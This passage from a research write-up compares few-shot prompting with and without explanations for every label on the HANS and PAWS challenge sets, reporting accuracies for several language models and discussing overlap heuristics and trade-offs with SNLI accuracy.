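Ordinary examples from SNLI or Quora are a more realistic test. Honda and Oka put eight of them in the prompt and measured accuracy on HANS and PAWS. They also tried a method in which each example comes with an explanation for every possible label, and the model must write such explanations itself before choosing:

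| Model | HANS, labels only (%) | HANS, all labels explained (%) | PAWS, labels only (%) | PAWS, all labels explained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.1 | 88.9 | 65.2 | 70.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.9 | 88.4 | 65.2 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.1 | 85.4 | 58.1 | 66.4 |
| Phi-4-14B | 81.0 | 84.5 | 69.5 | 75.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 74.7 | 81.7 | 48.6 | 42.0 |

Without zero-shot scores for comparison, the table cannot show whether the eight examples made the models rely more or less on overlap. Min and colleagues measured 82% on HANS for GPT-4o with no examples, 6 points lower than here. This gives no sign that the examples did harm, but Min and colleagues used a different prompt. PAWS remained difficult. If the test pairs came from the Quora portion, always answering "different meaning" would score about 70%, more than any of these models scored with labels only.

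The results for Gemini 2.0 Flash are the most useful for judging the finetuning experiments. Prompting the model to consider each label before answering raised its HANS accuracy by 12 points without changing its weights. That gain is larger than its average loss on the challenging sets after finetuning on SNLI. The same prompt lowered its SNLI accuracy from 87.2% to 84.0%, so prompting also involves a trade-off between familiar and unfamiliar pairs.
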